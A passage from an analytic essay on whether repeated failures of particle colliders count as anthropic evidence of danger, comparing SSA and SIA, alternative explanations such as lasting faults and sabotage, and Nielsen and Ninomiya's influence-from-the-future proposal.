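Yudkowsky also noticed that the September breakdown happened before the collider was due to produce collisions, so even a deadly collider could not yet have killed anyone. Allan Crossman, another commenter, concluded that the breakdown was not yet evidence but would become evidence once the collisions were overdue. Yudkowsky wondered whether this meant that we could foresee a change in our probabilities but were not allowed to make it now.

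That is what happens on Davis's assumptions. Imagine an engineer who knows that the machine is broken and cannot be repaired in time. On the day before the planned run, failures are equally common among living people whether the machine is deadly or safe. On the day after, they are five times as common if it is deadly, so her odds of danger rise fivefold. She has learned nothing in between that she wasn't already sure of. Ordinarily, someone who is certain she will change her opinion tomorrow without learning anything unexpected should change it today. With simon's calculation, her odds stay the same throughout.

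A commenter called steven also argued that if a deadly collider would leave us among the survivors, we should expect to live in a world where nobody was inclined to build one, not in one where it was built and then had a string of improbable accidents. Another commenter replied that people in worlds with colliders will find themselves there, however rare those worlds are. This is true, but the strength of the evidence depends on how rare they are.

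Suppose that many histories exist and that one in a hundred contains no collider. If colliders are deadly, then after thirteen attempts nearly all surviving people live in histories without one, because the other histories survive only if all thirteen attempts fail, which has a probability of less than one in a billion. In that case, someone who thinks of herself as a random survivor should not expect to see a collider at all. When she includes this in the calculation, the likelihood ratio in favour of danger can never exceed 100, even after a thousand failures. Davis gets a ratio of 1.2 billion from thirteen failures only by assuming that somebody built the machine and kept trying to run it.

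The same reasoning would also apply to almost anything people keep failing to do. One reader in *Seq Rerun How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many* asked whether putting off cleaning his desk, for increasingly unlikely reasons, was evidence that a clean desk would destroy the universe. Someone replied that it was, but that laziness would always remain the better explanation. Under Yudkowsky's original post, a commenter asked whether our failure so far to build an AI more capable than humans implied that such an AI would wipe us out, and Carl Shulman answered "No." By simon's argument, the delays in cleaning the desk are no evidence at all unless the danger of cleaning it somehow affects whether it gets cleaned.

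### The last prisoner

The case for counting failures as evidence is more persuasive when the people are all in one place. Crossman imagined that God creates ten people in red rooms and tosses a coin to decide whether to create ten million more in blue rooms. You turn on the light and see that your room is red. Crossman thought you should conclude that the blue rooms are almost certainly empty, because if they were full, you would have had only about a one-in-a-million chance of being in a red room. In the same way, someone who sees the collider fail should conclude that there is nobody in the histories where it ran.

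The commenter simon replied that this answer would change if Zeus had separately created, say, a trillion people in a green room. Your chance of being in a red room would then be tiny however the coin landed, and you could infer almost nothing about the blue rooms from the colour of your own. Crossman could not see why those people should matter unless you might have been one of them. The room example also differs from the collider because God's coin determines how many people ever exist, whereas a deadly collider kills people who are already alive, and this difference favours Crossman.

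Fallenstein's example does not have this difference. You are one of 10,000 people in a prison. Every morning, the guards choose nine tenths of the remaining prisoners at random and take them away without explanation. Some prisoners believe the guards free these people, and others believe the guards shoot them. On the fourth morning, the guards take nine of the last ten, and you are left alone.

If the guards shot the others, you are the only one of the 10,000 still alive, so any living member of the group would be in your position. If they freed the others, only one living member in 10,000 is still in prison. Following Davis, you would therefore favour the shooting theory by 10,000 to 1. Fallenstein considered this clearly wrong. What happens to people after they leave doesn't affect who stays behind, and before the first morning your chance of being the last prisoner was 1 in 10,000 under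 either theory.

It helps to imagine a thousand prisons, each with one last prisoner. In half of them the guards shoot the people they take away, and in the other half they free them. If every last prisoner infers that the others are dead, half will be wrong, even though each gave odds of 10,000 to 1. Crossman was less sure than Fallenstein. He argued that if the guards were shooting people, you could not have observed a decision to take you away, or at least not for long. But you could have known beforehand that such a decision was likely, and staying alive was as improbable if the guards were shooting people as staying in prison was if they were freeing them.

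In Fallenstein's second version, you are the only prisoner from the start, and each morning the guards roll a ten-sided die with one side marked "keep" and nine marked "take away". If it lands on "keep" four times, you have good reason to think that the die is loaded, but you still know nothing about what would have happened to you outside. Similarly, repeated failures are evidence that something, such as bad wiring or sabotage, is making the collider fail, but they are not evidence of what it would have done if it had worked.

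### Who changed their mind

Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the discussion, at first thought it was straightforward to use Bayes' rule to decide how far a selection effect explained the malfunctions. After reading the comments, he wrote that simon and Fallenstein had persuaded him. He added that he had already decided to accept SIA and its Presumptuous Philosopher, and that the argument further supported this view. His change of mind is therefore less independent than it might seem.

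Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He first rejected simon's proof with the single word "Fail", partly because he misread an arrow meaning "implies" as "greater than or equal to". After they cleared this up, he still held that survival leaves the probability of danger unchanged. When simon asked where this view came from, he said that it was roughly Bostrom's approach, SSA without SIA, and added, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach to take." Under the follow-up post, he admitted that his way of adding up the probabilities of different observers led to paradoxes, but said that everything else he had tried did too once people could be copied or merged.

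## Under which assumptions about observers do the failures count?

Yudkowsky thought that SSA without SIA supported his view of the failures, and Hanson thought that simon's argument fitted SIA. We can check both claims by counting the observers that each hypothesis implies. The derivation below is original to this report.

### Counting observers on every branch

Suppose many branches of history all exist, and the machine is either deadly on all of them or safe on all of them. On each branch, N observers live before anyone tries to run the machine. People then make n attempts, each with a chance z of failing whether or not the machine is deadly. If the branch survives, another M observers live afterwards. For simplicity, this leaves out people who live only between attempts.

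If the machine is deadly, a branch survives only when all n attempts fail, so the average branch has N + Mzⁿ observers. If the machine is safe, every branch has N + M observers. The average number of observers who can look back on n failures is Mzⁿ in both cases.

Under SSA, your chance of being one of those observers is their share of the total. That is Mzⁿ / (N + Mzⁿ) if the machine is deadly and Mzⁿ / (N + M) if it is safe. Dividing the first by the second gives

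likelihood ratio for danger = (N + M) / (N + Mzⁿ)

The result depends on how many earlier observers belong to the reference class. If only later observers belong, N is 0 and the ratio is 1/zⁿ. With Davis's figures of z = 1/5 and n = 13, the ratio is about 1.2 billion, so thirteen failures have the full effect Davis gave them. If the class has as many earlier observers as later ones, the ratio is 2 / (1 + zⁿ), which never exceeds 2 however many failures there are.

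SIA also multiplies the prior odds of danger by the ratio of observers, (N + Mzⁿ) / (N + M). This ratio is the reciprocal of the earlier fraction, so the two cancel, and the failures do not change the odds for any values of N, M, z and n.

| Assumption | Likelihood ratio after 13 failures | Odds of danger, starting from 1 to 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, later observers only (N = 0) | 1.2 billion | 1.2 to 1 |
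| SSA, 1,000 later observers for each earlier one | About 1,000 | 1 to 1 million |
| SSA, equal numbers (N = M) | Just under 2 | 1 to 500 million |
| SIA | 1 | 1 to 1 billion |

For SIA, the table gives the combined effect of both steps.

Even the smaller shifts under SSA do not come from the failures. Someone who lives before the first attempt and knows that people will make n attempts has a chance of being an early observer of N / (N + Mzⁿ) if the machine is deadly and N / (N + M) if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is the same as before, so she should make the whole shift before any failure occurs. This is the doomsday argument again, because a deadly machine reduces the total number of observers and so makes being an early one less surprising.

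The calculation also assumes that the machine is deadly everywhere or nowhere. If some branches had deadly machines and others had safe ones, SSA would give a ratio of 1, as Yudkowsky accepted.

### When there is only one history

Now suppose that only one history exists. The chance that it contains n failures is zⁿ whether the machine is deadly or safe. If it contains them, it has N + M observers, of whom M live afterwards. Under SSA, the probability of your evidence is zⁿ × M / (N + M) on both hypotheses, so the ratio is 1. SIA also gives 1, because the two histories that fit your evidence have the same number of observers and so get the same extra weight.

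Leaving all earlier observers out of the reference class again does not bring back the large ratio. A history in which a deadly machine ran would then contain nobody in the class, so SSA requires removing it from the possibilities. Removing it lowers the probability of danger, which cancels the effect of the failures. Yudkowsky got a different answer because he restored danger to its original probability after removing those histories, which SSA does not require.

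A commenter called trammell described a principle that would require it, in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. You would first pick a time at random, then pick a world that has observers at that time, keeping the original odds between the hypotheses, and then pick an observer. Under SSA, you pick the world first. The commenter did not think anyone endorses picking the time first.

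### Taylor's Cold War

Jessica Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow too*, reached the same conclusion about a single world, using an example in which the hypotheses differ in how likely people are to survive. She had expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow in this case, but found she had been applying SSA incorrectly.

In Taylor's example, a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, depending on factors such as how people and governments tend to behave in conflicts. The risk may be high or low, and the cold war may or may not happen, which makes four kinds of world that she treats as equally probable. A billion people live before the period of the cold war, and another billion live after it unless everyone has died.

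Someone who finds herself living after a cold war can rule out every world that had no cold war and every world destroyed by one. The high-risk world had a 1% chance of surviving and the low-risk world a 90% chance. Under SSA, she must also account for the probability of being in the later half of the population, which is one half in both surviving worlds. The odds are therefore 90 to 1 in favour of the lower risk, and the probability of the higher risk falls from 50% to about 1.1%.

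SIA reaches the same odds from a different starting point. Extinction halves the number of people in a world, so SIA gives worlds with an extinction half the weight. This puts the probability of the higher risk at 43.6% before she knows when she lives. Her survival therefore shifts the odds less. Once she knows that she lives after a cold war, she again compares 1% with 90%.

If she learned nothing from surviving, her odds would have stayed even, but they change under both assumptions. Taylor suggests that anyone who still believes she learned nothing should state a theory of observers precisely enough to apply it to other cases, so that others can check whether it is consistent and what else it implies.

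Her post also reports an argument from Michael Vassar. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If such wars were very likely, most observers would live after at least one of them, so we should expect to find traces of mass death in our past. We find none, which is evidence against a high risk even for someone who discounts the evidence of our survival.

Taylor generalizes from her example that SSA and SIA differ only when the remaining hypotheses contain different numbers of observers. In her example, every remaining world has two billion people, so SSA and SIA agree. If there are many branches, there are still fewer observers if the machine is deadly than if it is safe, even after all the failures are known, so SSA and SIA disagree.

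### Many planets and narrow reference classes

Commenters on Taylor's post pointed out that she had assumed only one inhabited world. Suppose instead that there are a hundred inhabited planets, all with the higher risk or all with the lower one, and that each has a cold war. On average, one planet survives under the higher risk and ninety survive under the lower. A billion people live on each planet before its war, and another billion live on each surviving planet afterwards. The share of all people who live after a war is then 1/101, or about 1%, under the higher risk and 90/190, or about 47%, under the lower.

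Finding yourself after a war now favours the lower-risk hypothesis by about 48 to 1 instead of 90 to 1. SSA therefore gives the higher-risk hypothesis a probability of about 2%, while SIA gives it 1.1%. The commenters were right that SSA gives the more worrying answer, but the gap is small if the reference class includes everyone. If the class contains only people who live after a cold war, being one of them is certain on both hypotheses, and the probability of the higher-risk hypothesis stays at 50%.

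Taylor thought this was an odd reference class. Someone who uses it learns nothing from surviving the first cold war but would learn something from surviving a second, because the people who lived between the two would then be earlier members of the class. Learning nothing from the second would require redefining the class after it. Davis's method has the same problem, because it multiplies the odds by five after each failure only if the class is redefined each time to exclude everyone who lived before that failure.

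One commenter suggested that the reference class might be narrow, containing only people who think about anthropic reasoning, most of whom began in the 1990s or later. A nuclear war would have hit the cities with universities, leaving few such people afterward. But a few people reasoned this way during the Cold War, including Dicke in 1961 and Carter in 1974. If the class had one early member for every hundred later ones, the ratio in the collider case could not exceed 101. The full effect would require a class with no early members.

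In the discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden replied to an example by trammell with a small example of his own. In trammell's example, a single planet has one observer in each of two periods, unless a supervolcano kills everyone after the first. The chance that it does is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two hypotheses are equally probable at the start. Under both SSA and SIA, an observer in the second period should assign the higher risk a probability of 5/14, or about 36%.

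Finnveden added a second planet with the same risk. SIA still gives about 36%, but SSA gives 38.5%. On either hypothesis, your planet's survival no longer determines how many observers there are, because the other planet may or may not have survived. Adding more planets increases the difference only slightly, and the SSA figure approaches 41% as their number becomes very large. It reaches 50% only if the reference class excludes observers in the first period.

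In reply, trammell said that this difference is left over from the doomsday argument, as a simpler case shows. Suppose that a single planet has either a 50% risk or none, again with even odds at the start. In the first period, the probability of the risk is 1/2 under SIA but 3/5 under SSA, because a risky world has fewer late observers. In the second period, it is 1/3 under both. With more planets, the total number of observers stays uncertain, so part of SSA's higher initial estimate remains. Under both principles, survival is still evidence of safety, just as a day without rain is evidence of a dry climate.

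Finnveden found this persuasive. He noted that an outside observer on Mars would have the same extra pessimism if she used the same reference class. If so, the effect does not depend on whether the disaster would have prevented one's own existence. He doubted that the effect is large in practice, since a reference class may contain many observers whose number does not depend on our survival. Those observers have the same effect in the collider formula as a larger N.

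The blogger Scott Alexander, who had asked about the paper in the same discussion, concluded that an anthropic shadow might exist if there are many planets and one accepts strange reference classes. He considered this no stranger than other anthropic paradoxes. His conclusion seems fair as a claim about what is logically possible, but it gives someone who has just seen a machine fail no reason to choose such a reference class.

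### What SSA and SIA cost

Adopting SIA would let us ignore the failures, but only because SIA strongly favours safe machines from the start. In the many-branch case with N = 0, it favours safe laws of physics by 1.2 billion to 1 before anyone looks at the record, simply because more people would exist under them.

The same reasoning gives the presumptuous philosopher his trillion-to-one preference for the more populous universe. If the astronomers ran their experiment anyway and it favoured the smaller universe by a million to one, he would still consider the larger universe a million times more probable. This is a serious objection, because evidence that strong ought to settle a question in astronomy.

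SSA can be just as presumptuous. *Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures*, a post on the philosophy blog umsu.de, discusses an example from the physicist Sean Carroll. Two theories differ only in whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti. If we are a random draw from all observers, then under the theory with lizards we would probably be lizards. We are not, so we seem to have strong evidence against that theory without having looked at Tau Ceti.

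The post replies that the name "Tau Ceti" already contains information about us. It refers to a star that we see from somewhere else, so a theory that puts lizards there does not predict that we are among them. This works for Tau Ceti, but a theory could instead place the ten trillion lizards somewhere without relating that place to us. Under SSA, our being human would then be evidence against that theory if the reference class includes lizards.

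SSA can also conflict with a known failure rate. Suppose there is a single history, with as many people before an attempt as there would be after it if humanity survived. Everyone knows that the machine is deadly and has a 1/5 chance of failing. Under SSA, someone who lives before the attempt should put the chance of failure at only 1/9. If the machine failed, many more people would live after the attempt, so she would have been less likely to find herself among the early ones. It is hard to believe that an engineer should lower her estimate of the chance of an electrical fault because of how many people might be born later.

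### Matching belief to known chances

Thomas (2021) avoids this conflict in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* by starting from ordinary situations. The philosopher David Lewis held that our confidence in an outcome should normally match its known chance, a rule he called the Principal Principle. If you know a coin is fair and have not seen how it landed, you should be 50% confident of heads.

Thomas applies the rule to people who know who they are and when they live, in the sense that their evidence leaves them at most one possible position in each possible world. In one of his examples, humanity has a 1/2 chance of ending after 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance of lasting until there have been 100 quadrillion. You then learn that you are the 70 billionth person. Thomas says you should still put the chance of an early end at 1/2, because you now know your position. The doomsday argument would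 instead multiply the odds of an early end by a million.

This implies that before learning your birth rank, you should have been almost certain that humanity would last. Thomas accepts this because a person who does not know who or when she is would be in a very strange situation, so we should not expect her opinions to look normal. In his 2024 paper, he adds that our ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on how a coin toss might affect the number of people who ever live.

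The rule also has consequences for people who do not know their position. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin decides whether Beauty wakes only on Monday (heads) or on both Monday and Tuesday (tails). On Tuesday she does not remember having woken before. If she learned that it was Monday, she would know her position and should assign heads a probability of 1/2. She should also assign heads 1/2 if she learned that it was either Monday after heads or Tuesday after tails. Before she learns either, she must therefore consider the three possible awakenings equally probable, which gives heads a probability of 1/3.

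SIA leads to the same answer, but Thomas does not need to assume that one's own existence is evidence for a larger population. He doubts the usual reason for that assumption, which is that the people in each world are a random selection from a stock of possible people. Even if they were, he argues, each of us might be certain of our own existence without evidence, and our existence would then be no evidence about how many other people there are.

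Dieks (2007) had earlier defended a similar view of the doomsday argument. He argues that if we forgot the date, our beliefs about the future should change drastically, then change back when we relearned it. He holds that we don't need to appeal to SIA, and that we can learn only from experience how probable doom was in the first place.

For the collider, the relevant known chance is the failure rate. An engineer who knows who she is should match her beliefs about failure to that rate, whether the collisions are deadly or safe. Then simon's argument applies, and seeing failures doesn't change her odds of danger. Whether the collisions are deadly is not a matter of chance, but the argument needs only the chance of failure. It also doesn't require her to decide which other observers she might have been.

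Thomas admits that his view has a problem if the universe is very large. Such a universe may contain exact duplicates of you and your surroundings, and you could have no evidence about which of them you are. His principle implies that you should favour theories with more duplicates, so his view still faces a narrower form of the presumptuous philosopher problem. Thomas accepts this as a drawback. The duplicates do not make the argument from failures work, however, because on average the number of them who remember thirteen failures is the same whether the machine is deadly or safe.

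## What else could explain a run of failures, and how can the explanations be told apart?

Someone who chooses a reference class in which failures count as evidence still has to compare danger with other explanations for the failures. Davis considered only one alternative, a safe machine that breaks one time in five for unrelated reasons. A machine can also keep failing because its design is wrong, somebody keeps damaging it, or the money has run out.

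### What happened to the colliders

Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993. *On the concepts of vacuum and mass and the search for higgs* (2012), by a member of the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee, describes a letter that he and two younger physicists sent to President Clinton that year explaining why construction should continue.

CERN sent the first beams around the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008. On 19 September, the helium leak shut the collider down during a test of the magnets without beams, and repairs took more than a year. On 3 November 2009, shortly before the restart, a piece of bread, apparently dropped by a bird, short-circuited outdoor electrical equipment, and some magnets began to warm up. The first collisions followed later that month.

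The collider began high-energy running in 2010 at 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts), an energy that *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) calls unprecedented. CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs boson on 4 July 2012. On 29 April 2016, a small animal, probably a marten, caused a short circuit at a transformer and stopped the machine for about a week.

The last proton beams circulated on 27 June 2026. By then, according to CERN Courier's *One last dance* (2026), the collider had delivered almost twice as many collisions as its original target. It is now shut down for an upgrade, and CERN's *The road to HiLumi* (2026) puts the restart in mid-2030.

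The machine was therefore safe at the energies it reached, but its success does not refute Davis's method. If we count the cancellation, the helium leak and the bread as three independent failures, the method multiplies the odds of danger by 5³, or 125. Odds of a billion to one against danger would become eight million to one against, so anyone who used the method with that prior would still not have expected a disaster.

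The 2016 accident shows that strange accidents also happen to safe machines. It was about as strange as the one with the bread, but by then the machine had been making high-energy collisions for six years without harming anyone.

### A fault that stops every attempt

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the machine has a lasting fault, such as a design mistake that will stop every attempt. The prior for danger is one in a billion, as before. We can grant Davis the disputed premise that a survivor of a deadly machine is certain to see failures. Any run of failures then has probability 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The lasting fault starts out a million times more probable than danger and remains so after any number of failures.

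The table adds the third possibility, a safe machine that fails one time in five.

| Failures in a row | Safe machine, unrelated failures | Lasting fault | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 5 | 24% | 76% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 13 | 1 in 1.2 million | 99.9998% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 | Practically zero | 99.9999% | 1 in 1 million |

After thirteen failures, a dangerous machine has just become more probable than a safe one with unrelated failures, as Davis calculated. But the two together have a probability of less than two in a million, because the lasting fault accounts for nearly all the rest. Even on Davis's premise, no run of failures can raise the odds of danger more than about a thousandfold, since about one safe machine in a thousand would also have failed every time.

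Failures that can share a cause are dependent, meaning that one makes another more likely. In this example, the first attempt has about a 20% chance of failing. After five failures, an engineer should put the chance of a sixth at about 81%, because by then she would suspect a lasting fault. If she multiplied the odds by five for each failure, she would be treating the sixth as just as surprising as the first.

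Sabotage and lost funding can also cause repeated failures. A group that has damaged the machine once may do it again, and a parliament that has refused to pay for it will probably refuse again next year. Both happen often enough that their priors must be far above one in a billion.

A stranger possibility is that something protects us. Christopher King, who argues that the anthropic shadow leads to inconsistent choices, calls this an "anthropic angel". It might be a powerful being who thinks the collider is dangerous and keeps breaking it, or some mechanism outside the universe that undoes each disaster. Few people would give this as high a prior as a design mistake. But an angel and a lasting fault both make every failure certain, so counting failures can't tell them apart.

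### When danger makes failure more likely

Failures are evidence of danger, without any assumption about observers, if a dangerous machine is more likely to fail than a safe one. The proof that failures change nothing assumed that the two are equally likely to fail. Suppose instead that an unknown physical law both makes the collisions deadly and disturbs the magnets, so that a dangerous machine fails half the time and a safe one a quarter of the time. Each failure then doubles the odds of danger, and thirty of them give

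1:10⁹ × 2³⁰ ≈ 1.07:1

An observer on Mars would make the same calculation. The disaster could not have killed her, but what she saw would still be a billion times more probable if the machine is dangerous than if it is safe.

This still leaves out the possibility of a lasting fault. A dangerous machine of this kind has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of failing thirty times in a row, while a machine with a lasting fault is certain to fail every time. Each failure doubles the odds of danger relative to a sound machine but halves them relative to a lasting fault. A lasting fault was a million times more probable than danger at the start, and after thirty failures it is about 10¹⁵ times more probable. The thirty failures offset the prior against danger only if engineers can rule out a lasting fault some other way.

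Conversely, a dangerous machine might fail less often than a safe one if its builders suspected the danger and took more care over every part, in which case each failure would be evidence that the machine is safe.

People can also make failure more likely when a machine is dangerous. Suppose there is a 20% chance of sabotage if the collisions are deadly, because someone at the laboratory may have worked it out, and a 10% chance if they are harmless, because some people fear any new machine. Discovering sabotage then doubles the odds of danger. If the same group strikes twenty times, the odds should still only double, because we learn little more from the later attacks about what the group knows. The cancellation of the American collider is even weaker evidence, because Congress was worried about the cost and would have been just as worried if the machine were harmless.

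### Influence from the future

The physicists Nielsen and Ninomiya (2007) proposed a law that would make colliders fail whether or not they were deadly. *Search for Effect of Influence from Future in Large Hadron Collider* suggests that nature avoids histories in which large numbers of Higgs particles appear, so a machine built to produce them would have some kind of bad luck before it could do so.

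Their idea starts from Richard Feynman's way of doing quantum mechanics, in which one adds up contributions from all possible histories. A quantity called the action determines how much each history contributes. The action is normally a real number, but Nielsen and Ninomiya gave it an imaginary part, S_I, and each history then has a probability proportional to e^(−2S_I). Since S_I depends on the whole history, including its future, later events can change the probability of earlier ones. If each Higgs particle increases S_I, then

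P(history with the machine) / P(history without it) ≈ C^(number of Higgs particles)

where C is less than 1.

Suppose C is 0.999999. A single particle barely changes the ratio, but ten million reduce it by a factor of about 22,000. If a machine would otherwise have had a 0.1% chance of failing before it made that many, its chance of failing would rise to about 96%. The theory does not specify the cause of the failure, which could be a bad connection or a vote in Congress.

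Nielsen and Ninomiya had to explain why nobody had noticed such an effect before. They argued that it disappears for light and for ordinary slow-moving matter. They admitted that CERN's older Intersecting Storage Rings, which kept fast particles circulating for long periods without unusual bad luck, would have refuted the theory. To save it, they assumed that magnetic monopoles exist, which nobody has confirmed. An assumption made for this purpose should lower the theory's prior probability.

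Their main evidence was that Congress had cancelled the American collider after a quarter of the tunnel had been built. In a second paper, *Test of Effect from Future in Large Hadron Collider; A Proposal* (2008), they called the cancellation "weak experimental evidence". They called their own model extremely unlikely to be true and said that testing it should hardly disturb the Large Hadron Collider's other work.

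### Why draw a card?

Their test was to draw a card from a very large stack before running the collider. Nearly all the cards would allow it to run freely, a few would limit its energy or the number of collisions, and one might require CERN to close it. If the theory was true, drawing a restrictive card would be one way for the production of Higgs particles to be avoided, so it would be far more likely than the proportion of such cards in the stack suggested.

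In their 2007 paper, Nielsen and Ninomiya proposed giving closure a chance of about 5 in a million. They started from the usual threshold for claiming a discovery in particle physics, a result that chance alone would produce less than about once in two million tries, and raised it tenfold to allow for searching in ten places at once. A 5-in-a-million risk of losing a machine worth 3.3 billion Swiss francs costs about 17,000 francs on average. They thought this might be worth paying even just to avoid damage, since a natural accident could kill people as well as destroy the machine.

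A card has an advantage over an accident because everyone knows its probability beforehand. Let *a* be the chance that an ordinary accident stops the collider for good, and *p* the chance of the closing card. Nielsen and Ninomiya assumed that if their theory was true, one or the other would stop the machine, with relative probabilities *a* to *p*. The card then has a probability of p/(a + p) if the theory is true and *p* if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of

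1 / (a + p)

The ratio for an accident is a/(a + p) divided by *a*, which equals the ratio for the card. If engineers knew *a* exactly, an accident would be as good evidence as the card.

But they do not know *a*, and an accident gives them a reason to think they had underestimated it. Nielsen and Ninomiya (2009), in *Card game restriction in LHC can only be successful!*, worked out how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the best estimate of *a* is one in a million, and the uncertainty is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The average value of *a* is then about 14 times the best estimate, or roughly 1 in 70,000, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. An accident is therefore much less surprising than the best estimate suggests.

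Accidents that people notice only after they happen can also seem more improbable than they should. A bird dropping bread on exactly the wrong piece of equipment is very unlikely, but it is only one of many strange ways for a collider to fail. If there were a thousand, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1%, and whichever one happened would look like a 1-in-100,000 coincidence. A card draw would avoid this problem because the closing card would be agreed in advance.

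Nielsen and Ninomiya had at least predicted in 2007 that something would go wrong, and the magnets failed a year later. But something was likely to go wrong with any new collider. In 2009, they estimated a two-thirds chance that the effect would stop the LHC if their theory was true. If a safe collider has Davis's 1/5 chance of failing, even a permanent breakdown would have favoured the theory by little more than 3 to 1.

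### What other physicists thought

In *Is the LHC doomed by signals from the future?* (2009), the physicist Ted Bunn quotes Sean Carroll, who called the proposal crazy, but "the good kind of crazy", because it came from following a well-defined idea to its consequences. Carroll saw no real reason to believe in an imaginary part of the action and thought the particular choice was contrived. He put the proposal's prior probability at less than one in a million.

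Bunn argued that the card test could not work. The closing card has to be more likely than an ordinary disaster. Otherwise, if the theory is true, a fire or an earthquake will probably stop the machine instead. The card also has to be less likely than the theory, or people who drew it would still think it was a coincidence. Both conditions can hold only if one already thinks the theory is more likely than all ordinary disasters combined.

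The formula above shows the same thing. If *r* is the prior odds of the theory, drawing the card raises them to r/(a + p). With a prior of one in a million and a one-in-a-thousand chance *a* of an ordinary accident, the odds can never exceed 1 to 1,000, however small we make *p*. And if *p* is much smaller than *a*, failing to draw the card is hardly evidence against the theory, because an accident is more likely than the card even if the theory is true. Nielsen and Ninomiya knew about the second problem and said that *p* should not be too small, but they had no answer to the first for someone as sceptical as Carroll.

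Iain Stewart, a computer scientist, argued that if the closing card came up, physicists would probably say they hadn't meant it and run the machine anyway. Drawing the card would then not prevent any Higgs particles, so the theory would not make the card any more likely to come up. *An iterated search for influence from the future* (Stewart, 2007) therefore proposed drawing a new card each day, week or month to decide only whether to run the collider during that period.

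He found that this would not expose the effect either. In his model, the chance of a "don't run" card in each period stays the same as it would be without any influence from the future, while successful runs become rarer and permanent failures more common. Hardware faults and outside causes, such as a war between CERN's member states, would still account for their usual shares of the failures. The record would look like that of an ordinary collider that was less reliable than its engineers had thought.

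In *LHC card games*, Silagadze (2010) half-jokingly defended the idea. He said it was "probably" crazy, but argued that backward causation made sense in some models of reality.

On the blog Practical Ethics, Sandberg compared Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory with the deadly collider. He noted that Hans Moravec had suggested in *Mind Children* (1988) that repeated failures of an accelerator might mean it destroyed the world whenever it worked. People would see the same record of failures under either idea, although under Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory no disasters would have happened anywhere. When he wrote the post, Sandberg put the chance that anything beyond faulty hardware was causing the failures at about 2 in a billion. This fits his earlier estimate of thirty failures if each failure roughly doubles the odds.

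He also described a version of the test with eleven dice, in which CERN would agree not to start the collider if all the dice came up ones. He gave the chance as one in 3 billion, but it is about 3 in a billion, or 1 in 363 million.

### After the Higgs boson

According to the 2007 paper, the theory would be falsified if CERN drew an ordinary card and no accident stopped the machine. Under the theory, the collider should have stopped before making more than a few Higgs particles. It made enough for two experiments to announce the particle's discovery in 2012, and then ran for most of the next fourteen years.

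This refutes the version in which the LHC could not run, but the later version was more flexible. Nielsen and Ninomiya had suggested that the effect begins only above some number of high-energy collisions, between the number produced by the Tevatron, an older American collider, and the number the cancelled machine would have produced. By their two-thirds estimate, the LHC had a one-in-three chance of falling below this limit, so its success reduced the odds of the theory only to a third of what they had been. The theory was already very improbable, and its remaining evidence was the cancellation, which they had noticed afterwards and which had ordinary explanations.

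Nielsen (2015), in *Influence from Future, Arguments*, still included the American collider's bad luck among many arguments for influence from the future. He listed the LHC's bad luck too, but admitted there had been too little of it. He hoped that some truly bad luck, perhaps in the following year, might yet convince people. If a theory can survive a successful run by raising its limit, a later breakdown should count for less in its favour, because the theory would have fitted either result.

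### What to look for instead of a number

To tell the explanations apart, we have to find where their predictions differ. The table lists each one's predictions.

| Explanation | Causes of the failures | Rehearsals without beams | The next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated accidents | Varied | Fail at the usual rate | Fails at the usual rate |
| Lasting fault | Usually the same | Often fail too | Fails until someone repairs it |
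| Sabotage | Varied, but with human traces | Depend on the saboteur's aim | Fails until someone stops the saboteur |
| Something that blocks the dangerous step | Varied | Usually succeed | Almost certainly fails |
| Deadly machine with nothing to block it | Varied | Fail at the usual rate | Fails at the usual rate |

The first and last rows are the same, as Simon's argument implies. At most, a pattern of failures can directly show that something is stopping the machine.

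Failure only at the dangerous step would be a strong sign of this. Suppose engineers rehearse the whole procedure ten times at full magnet current but without beams, and every rehearsal succeeds. They then try ten times with beams, and every attempt fails. If the beams made no difference, the chance that the ten failures among the twenty tries would all fall on the tries with beams is 1 in 184,756. This is good evidence that the beams matter, although an ordinary fault in the beam equipment would explain it too. The breakdown of September 2008 did not fit this pattern, because the magnets failed in a test without beams.

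The sign is less useful against Nielsen and Ninomiya's theory, in which the influence can act at any earlier time. It could make a rehearsal fail, or lead a parliament to withdraw funding twenty years beforehand.

A lasting fault is a less likely explanation when the failures have different causes. If a bad connection stops the machine, engineers repair it, and a bird then stops the machine somewhere else, the second failure probably didn't result from the first fault. The limit of a thousand in the earlier example no longer holds in the same way, and a long run becomes more surprising. But the causes must also be independent, because different failures can share an underlying cause. A laboratory that is short of money may have poor wiring, tired staff and inadequate fences.

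Testing the parts separately helps show how surprising a failure would be. The LHC has more than 1,600 superconducting circuits, and CERN checks them while they are cold, as they warm up and again at room temperature. It will test every sector again before, during and after cooling. If each circuit still had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a hidden fault after these tests, the chance of at least one fault would be about 15%, so a failure would not be surprising. If the tests reduced the chance per circuit to one in a million, the chance of at least one fault would be about 0.16%, and the chance of two independent failures of this kind would be about 1 in 400,000. The tests cannot rule out a fault that appears only when all the circuits work together, so the rehearsals are still necessary.

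The explanations also lead to different predictions about the next attempt. A lasting fault should cause more failures until somebody repairs it, and unrelated accidents should continue at their usual rate. King points out that if there is a hidden protector, every rescue is a reason to expect another. Someone who thinks that survivors merely remember the lucky histories should instead expect a machine with a 1/5 failure rate to run at the next attempt with a probability of 4/5, even if it has failed twenty times before.

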